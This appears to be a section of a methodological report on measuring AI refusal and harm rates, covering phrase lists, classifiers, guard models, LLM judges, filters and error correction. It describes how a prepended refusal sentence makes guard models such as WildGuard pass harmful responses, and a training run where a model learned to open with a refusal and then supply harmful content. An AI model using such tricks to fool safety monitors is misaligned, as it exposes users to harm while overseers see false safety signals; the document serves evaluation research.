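An evaluator can mistake incomprehension for caution, as Qwen3-32B's low harm rate in Yoruba showed. Anyanwu and colleagues had their annotators record whether each response showed that the model had understood the prompt. Three of the other models show how differently low or high harm rates can arise in Yoruba:

| Model | Rejected | Harmful | Understood |
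|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1% | 41% | 72% |

Gemini understood most of the prompts and rejected more than half, so its low harm rate probably reflects caution. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful content less often in Yoruba than in English (11% against 34%), but it understood hardly any Yoruba, and some of its responses repeated the prompt. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the prompts, but its rejection rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba. Its harm rate rose from 18% to 41%, which looks like a failure of its safety training.

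The rejection rate can depend heavily on the labelling rule. The annotators found that only 3% of Llama 3.1 8B's Yoruba responses engaged substantively with the prompt. The study doesn't count the others as refusals, so the rejection rate is 0%. *PowerBench* counts filler and off-topic text as rejections, so the same responses could give a rate of around 90% under its rule.

Comprehension scores are also hard to compare between models that refuse often. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% in English, lower than in Yoruba, which can't reflect how well it knows the two languages. It rejected 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators may have felt that a short refusal didn't show understanding. But Gemini rejected 69% of the English prompts and scored 98%, perhaps because its refusals mentioned the content of the request more often.

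Another check, which doesn't require anyone to judge comprehension, is to test the model on harmless prompts in the same language. In English, Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B rejected 89.5% of harmful prompts and 0.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba it barely distinguished between the two, rejecting 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. Without the harmless prompts, the 43.5% rate could be mistaken for moderate caution.

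Poor comprehension doesn't explain every failure in these languages. Aziz and colleagues also found that in three models, internal activations distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in all six low-resource languages, even where the models seldom refused. A model can therefore answer a request even when its activations contain a usable signal that the request is harmful.

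## How rejections are detected automatically

After deciding how to label partial answers and clarifying questions, evaluators need a program that can label thousands of responses. Most use a list of phrases, a small classifier, a guard model or a judge model, and some also count the blocks a filter reports. These tools can differ by more than 20 percentage points on the same responses.

### Phrase lists

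The simplest detector searches each response for typical refusal wording:

1. The evaluator writes a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI".
2. A program puts the list and the responses into the same format. If it skips this step, "can't" with a curly apostrophe won't match "can't" with a straight one.
3. A response that contains any of the phrases counts as a refusal, and every other response counts as compliance.

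Two lists are especially common. One comes from the paper that introduced AdvBench, which counted an attack on a model as successful if the response contained none of the listed phrases. The other has 31 phrases and comes from HarmBench, a later benchmark of such attacks. The HarmBench list is called "refusal prefixes", but *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) searched for its phrases anywhere in the response. Searching only the start would miss a refusal that follows a sentence of discussion, but searching the whole response wrongly flags a cover letter as a refusal if it says "I cannot wait to join your team".

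Phrase matching takes almost no compute, and anyone with the same list and responses will get the same result. Its main weakness is that it counts any response without a listed phrase as compliance. Under the AdvBench rule, a refusal in unusual words, a string of nonsense and an empty response all count as successful attacks.

### Classifiers, guard models and judges

A small fine-tuned classifier learns to identify refusals from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that isn't on a list of refusal phrases. LibrAI's Longformer sorts responses into six kinds, ranging from declining to help to following the instruction, and the evaluator has to decide which of them count as rejections. ProtectAI's DistilRoBERTa has only two classes, rejection and normal output. Both run quickly on ordinary hardware. DistilRoBERTa takes at most 512 tokens and Longformer 4,096, so if a model writes 600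 tokens of warnings before it answers, DistilRoBERTa does not process the answer.

Some guard models, such as WildGuard, label refusals as well as harm, so an evaluator can calculate a rejection rate from their labels. WildGuard reads the prompt as well as the response, which helps because the same words can be a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. For example, "No, that would be dangerous" is an answer to the question "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?" but a refusal of the request "Help me mix bleach and ammonia".

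An LLM judge also reads the prompt and the response, along with written criteria. It is the most flexible detector, because the evaluator can tell it how to label partial answers, but it needs a call to a large model for every response. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, instead fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human refusal labels. The resulting judge takes little compute to run, but its labelling rule is fixed by training.

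*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes safety tests of two public-facing chatbots at Singapore's government technology agency. The chatbots responded in noticeably different ways because they had different configurations and purposes. An automated judge detected refusals most effectively, and the same judge could handle both chatbots.

### Blocks by filters

A filter is a separate program that checks the prompt before the model receives it, or the response before the user does. If it blocks the prompt, the API may return an error or no text. If it withholds the response, the text may break off partway. Many APIs also return a stop reason, a short code for why the text ended. A value such as "refusal" or "content_filter" indicates a rejection, while other values indicate that the model finished normally or reached its length limit.

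Evaluators who save only the text lose these codes. A blocked response may then be an empty string, which a phrase list will count as compliance.

If filter blocks count as rejections, the rejection rate measures the whole application rather than the model alone. Suppose an application receives 100 harmful prompts. Its input filter blocks 30, the model declines 50 of the remaining 70, and the output filter withholds 15 of the model's 20 answers. The application has rejected 95 prompts, but the model has declined only 50. The model might have declined anywhere from 50 to 80 if it had received all 100, and the evaluator would have to switch off the input filter or query the model directly to find out.

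Goh and colleagues recommend testing the whole application as a black box, because users experience the system prompt, the model and the filters together. This is the right approach for deciding whether to release a chatbot, but it is less suitable for comparing models or training methods, because a strict filter can make a permissive model look cautious. A filter can also increase over-refusal by blocking benign prompts that the model would have answered.

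Refusals by a model and blocks by a filter are easy to confuse when a study includes both open and closed models. Quan and colleagues ran open-weight models themselves and used the default API for closed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 rejected all 631 of their prompts, which asked for designs of toxic proteins. The 100% rate doesn't show whether the rejections came from the models or from a filter.

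### Three detectors and 200 responses

Quan and colleagues also compared three detectors with human labels. They took 200 responses from across their 32 models and had two annotators label each one as refusal or compliance. The annotators agreed on 90.5% of the responses and settled the others by discussion, ending up with 94 refusals and 106 cases of compliance. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

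| Detector | Refusals found (of 94) | Compliant responses wrongly flagged (of 106) | Accuracy | Reported rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench phrase list | 53 | 4 | 77.5% | 28.5% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 84 | 2 | 94% | 43% |
| Human annotators | 94 | 0 | | 47% |

The phrase list missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. Its precision was 93%, but precision doesn't account for missed refusals. An evaluator using the list would report a rejection rate of 28.5% instead of the 47% that people found.

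The SORRY-Bench judge missed 7 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 compliant responses as refusals. These errors partly cancelled, so it counted 100 refusals instead of 94 and overstated the refusal rate by only 3 points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, 12 compared with 20, but 10 of them were missed refusals, so its error in the rate was slightly larger, at 4 points too low.

This cancellation depends on the mix of refusals and other responses. With the same judge, the measured rejection rate would be about 12% for a model that never refused, because the judge wrongly flags 13 in 106 non-refusals, and about 93% for a model that always refused.

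These error rates can't hold for every model in the study. The judge labelled half of the sample as refusals, but the average refusal rate across the 32 models was about 20%, so refusals must have been overrepresented in the sample. Ten models had a refusal rate of 0%, which would be practically impossible if the judge wrongly flagged 12% of each model's compliant responses. Its false positives probably came from a few models whose answers resemble refusals. Measuring the judge's error rate for one model therefore requires human labels for that model's responses.

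Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge for the full study, although GPT-4o was more accurate. The SORRY-Bench judge runs on a single graphics card, whereas using GPT-4o would have required about 20,000 paid calls.

### Better results on XSTest

Phrase matching did much better in Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Three of the researchers labelled responses to XSTest's 450 prompts. Phrase matching agreed with their labels on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite a test by Cao and colleagues, also with three annotators, in which phrase matching came close to human judgement on XSTest and a similar dataset.

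The 90.0% and 96.3% are somewhat inflated because they cover only the 401 responses on which all three researchers agreed. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time, which means it matched on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses. Quan and colleagues kept disputed responses in their sample, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with the 90.0%. But phrase matching agreed with each of the three researchers on 84% to 88% of the XSTest responses, still well above its 77.5% in the protein study.

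WildGuard sometimes labels a response a refusal when people do not. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what kind of food the friend liked, and WildGuard labelled this a refusal. It did the same when a model said it couldn't give specific advice on killing bed bugs and then offered general information. Joad and colleagues consider such responses ambiguous rather than clear classifier errors. Their study covers many kinds of non-compliance, including replies to incomplete requests, so a broad label is reasonable there. But anyone using WildGuard to measure over-refusal would count the model's question about food as a failure.

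### Refusals that contain an answer

A judge can also report far too many refusals. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. The models had to answer with a number on a scale, and a response without one counted as a refusal. The detector combined a phrase search with a judge, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

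Three annotators reviewed 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 (27.2%) contained an answer. The annotators almost always agreed, so these cases were clear to human readers. In some, the model wrote that it had no survey data but still estimated a number. In others, it was supposed to answer as a resident of a particular country but instead wrote that an AI has no personal opinions and gave a number as an illustration.

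Zahraei and colleagues then ran a rule-based check on all 218,901 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals. It marked 79,818 of them (36.5%) as probably not genuine. That figure is less certain than the annotators' 27.2%. The check had marked 138 of the 500 reviewed responses (27.6%), and the annotators disagreed with 15 of those. The nine-point gap between the sample and the full collection is also larger than chance would normally produce. The 36.5% and the 27.2% cover only false positives, because nobody reviewed the responses that the judge had labelled as answers.

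The judge's errors changed the average result only slightly but greatly distorted the results for a few models. The study's main measure is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the refusal rate on benign ones. After the researchers relabelled the marked responses as answers, the average gap across the 26 models fell from 7.3 percentage points to 6.2. For FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic-specialised model, it fell from 20.5 points to 1.9, and for Aya-Expanse-8B from 27.3 to 11.6. Both models tend to write long, hedged, off-topic replies. Most of FANAR's apparent caution on sensitive subjects therefore came from the judge's errors.

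### Using a safety label as a refusal label

Some guard models only label text as safe or unsafe, and it can be tempting to get a rejection rate from them as well. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on four versions of Gemma-2-9B with XSTest's 250 benign prompts. They calculated the over-refusal rate once by phrase matching and once with Llama Guard 3:

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Phrase matching | Llama Guard 3 |
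|---|---|---|
| Base model, before safety training | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Trained on example responses | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on examples with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse responses | 31.6% | 0.8% |

Phrase matching found that the second version refused 90 of the 250 benign prompts, while Llama Guard found no refusals. Llama Guard classifies text by whether it is safe, so it correctly labels "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as safe even though the user got no answer. A developer who relied on that label would conclude that over-refusal had disappeared when it may have affected more than a third of the prompts.

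The base model shows the opposite pattern. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a base model doesn't use standard refusal phrases, so phrase matching misses its refusals while Llama Guard can still detect them. A simpler explanation is that Llama Guard classified eight of the base model's responses as unsafe, which would have nothing to do with refusal. The comparison has no human labels, so the phrase-matching figures are uncertain too, but errors in phrase matching are unlikely to explain a 36-point gap.

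Treating every safe response to a harmful prompt as a rejection doesn't work either, because a model can also answer harmlessly.

### Phrasing, language and prompts

A detector's accuracy depends partly on how the model words its refusals. Phrase lists work best on models that learned stock refusals, and training can change that wording, as it did for Kim and Kim's models. A developer who makes refusals more conversational could therefore lower the measured rejection rate even if the model declines just as often.

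A model that writes out its reasoning may write "I cannot help with this" while it thinks, then decide that the request is harmless and answer it. Evaluators who search the full output may therefore be counting refusals that the user never received. In one of their analyses, Nguyen and colleagues had to remove the reasoning before they could tell refusals from compliance.

An English phrase list won't recognise a refusal in Chinese, and a translated list may miss the expressions that Chinese models typically use. The language can also vary within one study. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, collected more than 1.4 million responses from four Chinese models, many of them generated under instructions to imitate a particular person. Under 5% of the responses were in another language. For example, replies for one persona from Japan were sometimes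 in Japanese. The researchers translated the responses in other languages into Chinese before analysing them. A persona could also affect detection in Chinese, because a model that imitates someone's way of speaking may decline in that person's style.

Judges can handle many languages, although the one that Aziz and colleagues used reported somewhat too many refusals.

The accuracy of a rejection detector depends on the prompts, because ordinary answers to some prompts contain phrases that are typical of rejections. If a user asks for a letter of apology to a landlord, a good answer may well contain "I'm sorry". On survey questions, "I don't have personal opinions" often comes just before the requested number. A detector that works well on XSTest could do badly on prompts like these.

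Goh and colleagues advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human labels. The sample used for this check should come from the same models, languages and prompts used to measure the rejection rate, because the accuracy figure in a detector's documentation was measured on different data.

### Several responses to the same prompt

A model can reject a prompt once and answer it the next time because its output is normally partly random. Quan and colleagues submitted each prompt once and minimised this randomness where the software allowed it. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show how often a user with ordinary settings would get an answer.

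Liu and colleagues kept the randomness and generated three responses for every combination of persona, social group and prompt wording. For a smaller set of prompts, they made ten separate requests each, with no memory of earlier attempts. Evaluators can summarise such repeats in different ways. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model rejects prompt $i$ on any one attempt, with $N$ prompts and $k$ attempts at each. On average:

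$$\text{share of responses that are rejections} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

$$\text{share of prompts rejected every time} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

The second formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose model A rejects each harmful prompt with 90% probability, while model B always rejects 80 of 100 prompts and rejects each of the other 20 half the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
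|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are rejections | 90% | 90% |
| Prompts rejected in all 3 attempts | 73% | 82.5% |
| Prompts rejected in all 10 attempts | 35% | 80% |

Both models have a rejection rate of 90% if the evaluator counts every response equally. But a user who tries each prompt ten times will get at least one answer to about 65% of the prompts with model A and only about 20% with model B. Requiring a rejection in every attempt makes sense for harmful prompts because a determined user can try again.

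The same rule is misleading for benign prompts. If a model rejects a harmless question nine times out of ten, it will probably answer at least once in ten attempts, and the question won't count as over-refusal. The share of all responses that are rejections better measures how often ordinary users encounter over-refusal.

Detection errors also add up under the stricter rule, which requires a rejection in every attempt, because a single missed refusal makes it look as if the model answered the prompt. The SORRY-Bench judge detected 92.6% of refusals in Quan and colleagues' sample. If its errors were independent, it would detect all three refusals of a prompt 79% of the time and all ten only 46% of the time. The real figures would probably be higher, since a model tends to refuse the same prompt in similar words and the judge would often detect all of the refusals or none. Evaluators who use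 this rule should still have people read the responses that the detector labelled as answers, especially where it labelled every other response to the same prompt as a refusal.

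## How wording and style mislead guard models and judges

A guard model's labels can match human labels well on one set of responses and badly on another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that WildGuard missed only one of the 50 harmful responses in its sample (2%). *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) found that WildGuard missed 33% of 282 harmful responses, even though these came from the test set published with the model. Harm is easier to recognise in some collections than in others, but wording and style unrelated to harm also affect how guards and judges label responses.

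### Why a good test score can mislead

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) describes how a test set can hide a judge's reliance on apologies. If 80% of the safe responses in the set contain an apology, a judge can agree closely with the human labels by treating apologies as a sign of safety. The test cannot distinguish that judge from one that recognises harm. The difference appears only when the judge scores a model that apologises and then gives harmful advice.

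The data used to train WildGuard has a similar pattern. Feng and colleagues counted the labels on its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

All 10,651 refusals have the label "unharmful". A program that labelled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would label 89% of these responses correctly without being able to recognise harm. The pattern probably arises because developers of such datasets often collect harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training.

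### The same content in a different style

Eiras and colleagues tested whether style alone could change a guard model's classification. They took 100 human-labeled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the responses were.

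They then ran four guard models on every version. The published error rates imply these counts for the original responses and the stories:

| Guard model | Harmful responses missed (of 50) | Harmless responses flagged (of 50) | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55% → 47% |
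| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54% → 58% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% on the stories. The true harm rate was 50% in both versions, but an evaluator using this classifier would have reported a harm rate 16 points lower for the stories. With Llama Guard 3, the stories would have seemed slightly more harmful. The result of comparing a model that writes plainly with one that tends to write stories could therefore depend on the choice of guard.

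Each miss rate is based on only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 36% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Its 12 extra misses are still unlikely to be due to chance, because it scored the same 50 responses in both styles. The evidence for WildGuard is weaker, since its rise comes from five responses, and Llama Guard's change from two misses to one is too small to be informative. The other styles had less effect. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24% but hardly changed the other guards' rates, and bulleted lists made little difference to any guard.

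Deliberate manipulation of the outputs had much larger effects, and in some tests WildGuard missed every harmful response.

### Refusal wording as evidence of safety

Feng and colleagues tested directly whether guards treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. They inserted one short sentence into each of the 282 harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. Three of the sentences were refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Three were controls, including a statement that Paris is the capital of France. This table shows the share of harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start, changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful:

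| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

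A single apologetic refusal was enough to change 37.7% of WildGuard's verdicts. WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful responses before the refusal was inserted, so it would have caught only about 30% afterwards. Control sentences almost never changed its verdicts, which rules out the extra text itself as the cause. Fragments had less effect than complete refusals. "I cannot" changed under 5% of verdicts, "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21%, and "fulfill your request" changed none. WildGuard therefore seems to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to individual words.

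The problem is much smaller in some other guards. For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals changed the verdict only about two percentage points more often than the controls did. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help. This variety may have kept the guards from relying on refusal wording. The comparison can't prove this, because the guards also differ in other ways, and the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did nearly as well, and their training data is undisclosed.

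Feng and colleagues also repaired guards without retraining them, by switching off a small set of internal components that the shortcut depended on. Across the seven guards other than the Nemotron models, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, slightly below the 4.2% that the control sentences had changed before the repair. The guards' average F1 score hardly moved, so they lost little of their ability to detect harm in unaltered responses. The repair was less successful for GuardReasoner 1B, where refusals still changed 11.7% of verdicts, and it requires access to the guard's weights.

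General language models can make the same mistake when they act as judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had 11 models, most of them from 2024, compare a response with a copy of itself that began with an apology. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo rated the copy with the apology safer almost every time, and most of the other judges also tended to choose it. Command R tended to choose the version without the apology, while Command R Plus nearly always returned a tie. Judges that agreed more with human labels weren't necessarily less sensitive to such wording.

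Comparing near-identical texts exaggerates the practical effect of apologies. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points.

### How one sentence can change both rates

Some guards label both refusals and harm, so one misleading sentence can cause two errors. Feng and colleagues tested this on the 282 harmful responses. On average, inserting one refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm label from harmful to unharmful in 26% of cases and its refusal label from compliance to refusal in 33%. When the harm label changed, the refusal label also changed 62% of the time.

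Suppose a developer's new model gives the same harmful answers as the old one but begins each with a refusal. Going by those averages, the harm rate measured with WildGuard would fall by about 26 points and the rejection rate would rise by about 33 points. The two changes would seem to confirm each other, although users could still read all the harmful content.

Measuring the two rates with separate tools may not solve this. If an evaluator pairs a phrase list with a guard model, as Arditi and colleagues did, an opening "I'm sorry" matches the list and may also lead the guard to label the response safe. The errors are less closely linked in some guards. With the larger Qwen3Guard, the refusal label changed in only 19% of the cases where the harm label did.

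Training can also produce this kind of response without anyone inserting a sentence. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with WildGuard's scores as the reward for safe behaviour. They used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to find harmful responses that WildGuard had scored as safe with high confidence. In one training run, such responses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

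Qwen3Guard, used as a further check, labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. It may share WildGuard's weakness, or gpt-oss-120b may have been too strict. No one checked these responses by hand, and the increase in a second training run was small enough to be chance. The result is still a plausible example of the circular evaluation described earlier.

### False alarms and attack success rates

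Apologies and refusals mostly cause guards to miss harm, but false positives can make a model look less safe than it is. False positives matter especially for the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts (often adversarially reworded) that get a response the scorer labels harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited such labels for outputs from four open-weight models. The prompts came from 100 HarmBench requests, submitted unchanged or with one of several attack methods.

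A classifier called StrongREJECT first scored all the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of the ones it had flagged as harmful. They judged 1,437 (22%) to be harmful and 5,205 (78%) to be harmless. (The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round and gives the total as 6,442 in one place. The counts add up to 6,642, and its description of the labels confirms that harmless ones were more common.)

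StrongREJECT's precision on this collection was therefore only 22%. The human labelers counted a response as harmful if it complied with the request, even if it was factually wrong, so the low precision isn't due to them excluding instructions that wouldn't work. The 22% depends on the mix of models and attack methods and isn't a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision.

False positives inflate the attack success rate most when an attack generates many outputs for each prompt, because evaluators usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any one of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless outputs 63% of the time. A method can then appear successful just because it generates more outputs for the judge to misclassify.

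The audit found signs of this. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not for harmful responses that the judge missed, which the audit can't estimate because people labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

The researchers also tested four other guards and judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the model that had written the responses. When the models received the requests unchanged, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

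These results are compatible with the high agreement reported elsewhere. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 are cases that have already misled or alarmed another judge. If it is right about all the refusals and half of the difficult cases, its accuracy is 95%. But the attack success rate may depend almost entirely on the difficult cases, where the judge is no more accurate than a coin flip. The title's comparison is fair for such cases but not for the full range of outputs a judge normally sees.

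Combining several judges helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. On some prompts in the audit, nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Lee and colleagues found a similar overlap in missed harm. Jev, a commercial safety judge, rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with high confidence. WildGuard also missed 16 of those 30, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three.

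### Recent models as judges

Newer general models can agree closely with people on ordinary outputs. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that act in physical environments, GPT-5's labels on 400 responses agreed with two human experts' labels at a kappa of 0.86 to 0.87. Rescoring five models with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed their results by at most 1.5 percentage points. The experts worked from reference answers and fixed criteria, which probably made agreement easier than on an open question about harm.

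*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and human labels on whether a response gave usable harmful content. The test covered 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages, and the judge was similarly reliable in each. Only one person labelled the responses, so the test doesn't show how often other people would have disagreed.

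A newer or more capable judge doesn't always agree with humans more often. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges on 200 responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama Guard 2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 82%.

GPT-4o-mini's errors were also lopsided. It labelled 100 of the responses unsafe and 100 safe, while the human labellers marked 112 unsafe. With 14 disagreements in total, it must have passed 13 harmful responses as safe and wrongly flagged one harmless response. The paper calls its harm rates "mild under-estimates", but if 13% of the responses this judge labels safe are typically harmful, the underestimate could be substantial for a model whose responses it mostly labels safe.

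Lee and colleagues tested frontier models on much harder cases, including ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but that carried a final human label of "harmful". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one. However, the two annotators agreed little better than chance overall (a kappa of 0.21), and they never both labelled any of the ten harmful. The frontier models may therefore have missed subtle harm, or they may have agreed with the annotator who saw none. On another set of difficult responses, which Jev was uncertain about, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini.

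Recent judges still react to changes in wording, particularly when harm is less obvious. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges translated versions of the same responses. The judges were generally more consistent about violence and crime than about topics such as financial advice. Command-A gave the translations of an advice response the same safety label almost 99% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. It labelled nearly everything the same way, so the 99% is weak evidence that it would recognise the same problem in another language. The judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on English paraphrases of the advice. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency and not accuracy.

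Judges don't always follow written criteria, so telling a judge to ignore apologies and look only at the content may not work. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different definitions of safety. When the definition in the prompt conflicted with the one learned in training, the judges tended to keep applying the learned one. They were better at using new facts. Explaining unfamiliar slang and recent events raised their average F1 score by 0.06 on prompts written to require that knowledge.

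Most of these tests concerned prompts rather than responses, and none asked a judge to disregard an apology. Eiras and colleagues and Feng and colleagues didn't test frontier models, so it is unclear how much a story-like style or an opening refusal would affect GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator can check this for a particular judge by adding a refusal to some human-labeled harmful responses, rewriting others in the style of the model under test, and having the judge score the original and altered versions.

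## How classifier errors change the reported rates, and how to correct them

An evaluator who knows a scorer's sensitivity and specificity can use a short formula to calculate how much the scorer's errors change the reported rate, and can rearrange it to estimate the true rate. When toxic output is rare, though, this estimate can be so imprecise that human labels on a random sample, without the scorer, would have given a better one.

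### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let $\pi$ be the true toxicity rate, $Se$ the classifier's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The classifier flags a share $Se$ of the toxic outputs and a share $1 - Sp$ of the harmless ones, so the reported rate $r$ is:

$$r = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Take 10,000 outputs, 200 of them toxic (2%), and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. It flags 160 of the 200 toxic outputs and 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. That makes 454 flags, so the reported rate is 4.5%, and only 35% of the flags are right. Here are the results for the same classifier at other true rates:

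| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 21% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 35% |
| 3% | 5.3% | 45% |
| 13% | 13.0% | 80% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 92% |

A model with a true toxicity rate of 3% produces toxic outputs three times as often as one with a rate of 1%, but its reported rate is only 1.4 times as high because most of the outputs flagged for each model are false positives.

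At a true rate of about 13%, the false positives and the missed toxic outputs cancel out. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested Jev, give the general formula for the crossover as $(1 - Sp) / (2 - Se - Sp)$ in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Most toxicity rates for current chat models are low, so the reported rates are probably too high unless the classifier hardly ever flags harmless text. Under a strong attack, harm rates can be high enough that the reported rates are too low.

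The classifier also shrinks the reported difference between models. If its error rates are the same for both models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$, known as Youden's $J$. Here $J$ is 0.77, so a true gap of one percentage point becomes 0.77 points, and the false positives add noise. If the true rates are 2% and 3%, making the gap twice its standard error would take about 1,950 outputs per model with a perfect scorer and about 6,300 with this one.

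### Which errors make a model look safer

The formula also works for rejections, with the true rejection rate in place of $\pi$. This table shows how each kind of error affects our impression of a model.

| Rate | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate | Rate too high, model looks less safe | Rate too low, model looks safer |
| Rejection rate on harmful prompts | Rate too high, model looks safer | Rate too low, model looks less safe |
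| Rejection rate on benign prompts | Rate too high, model looks overcautious | Rate too low, model looks more helpful |

The same detector can underestimate the rejection rate on harmful prompts and overestimate it on benign ones, because missed refusals outnumber false positives when refusals are common but not when they are rare. With the phrase list's error rates in Quan and colleagues' test, a model that rejects 90% of harmful prompts and 2% of benign ones would have reported rates of 51% and 4.8%. It would look both less safe and more overcautious than it is.

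Over-refusal rates are often low enough for false positives to distort them substantially. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal rates between 0.33% and 6.00% for eight models on a pool of benign English prompts that look dangerous. The rate for the largest DeepSeek-R1 version was 1.28%. If the detector found 90% of refusals and wrongly flagged 1% of answers, the true rate would be about 0.3%. The detector's false positive rate was evidently below 1% for Baichuan2, since that model's reported refusal rate was only 0.33%, but it may not have been as low for the other models.

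### A reversed ranking

Errors can also put two models in the wrong order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True toxicity rate | 2% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
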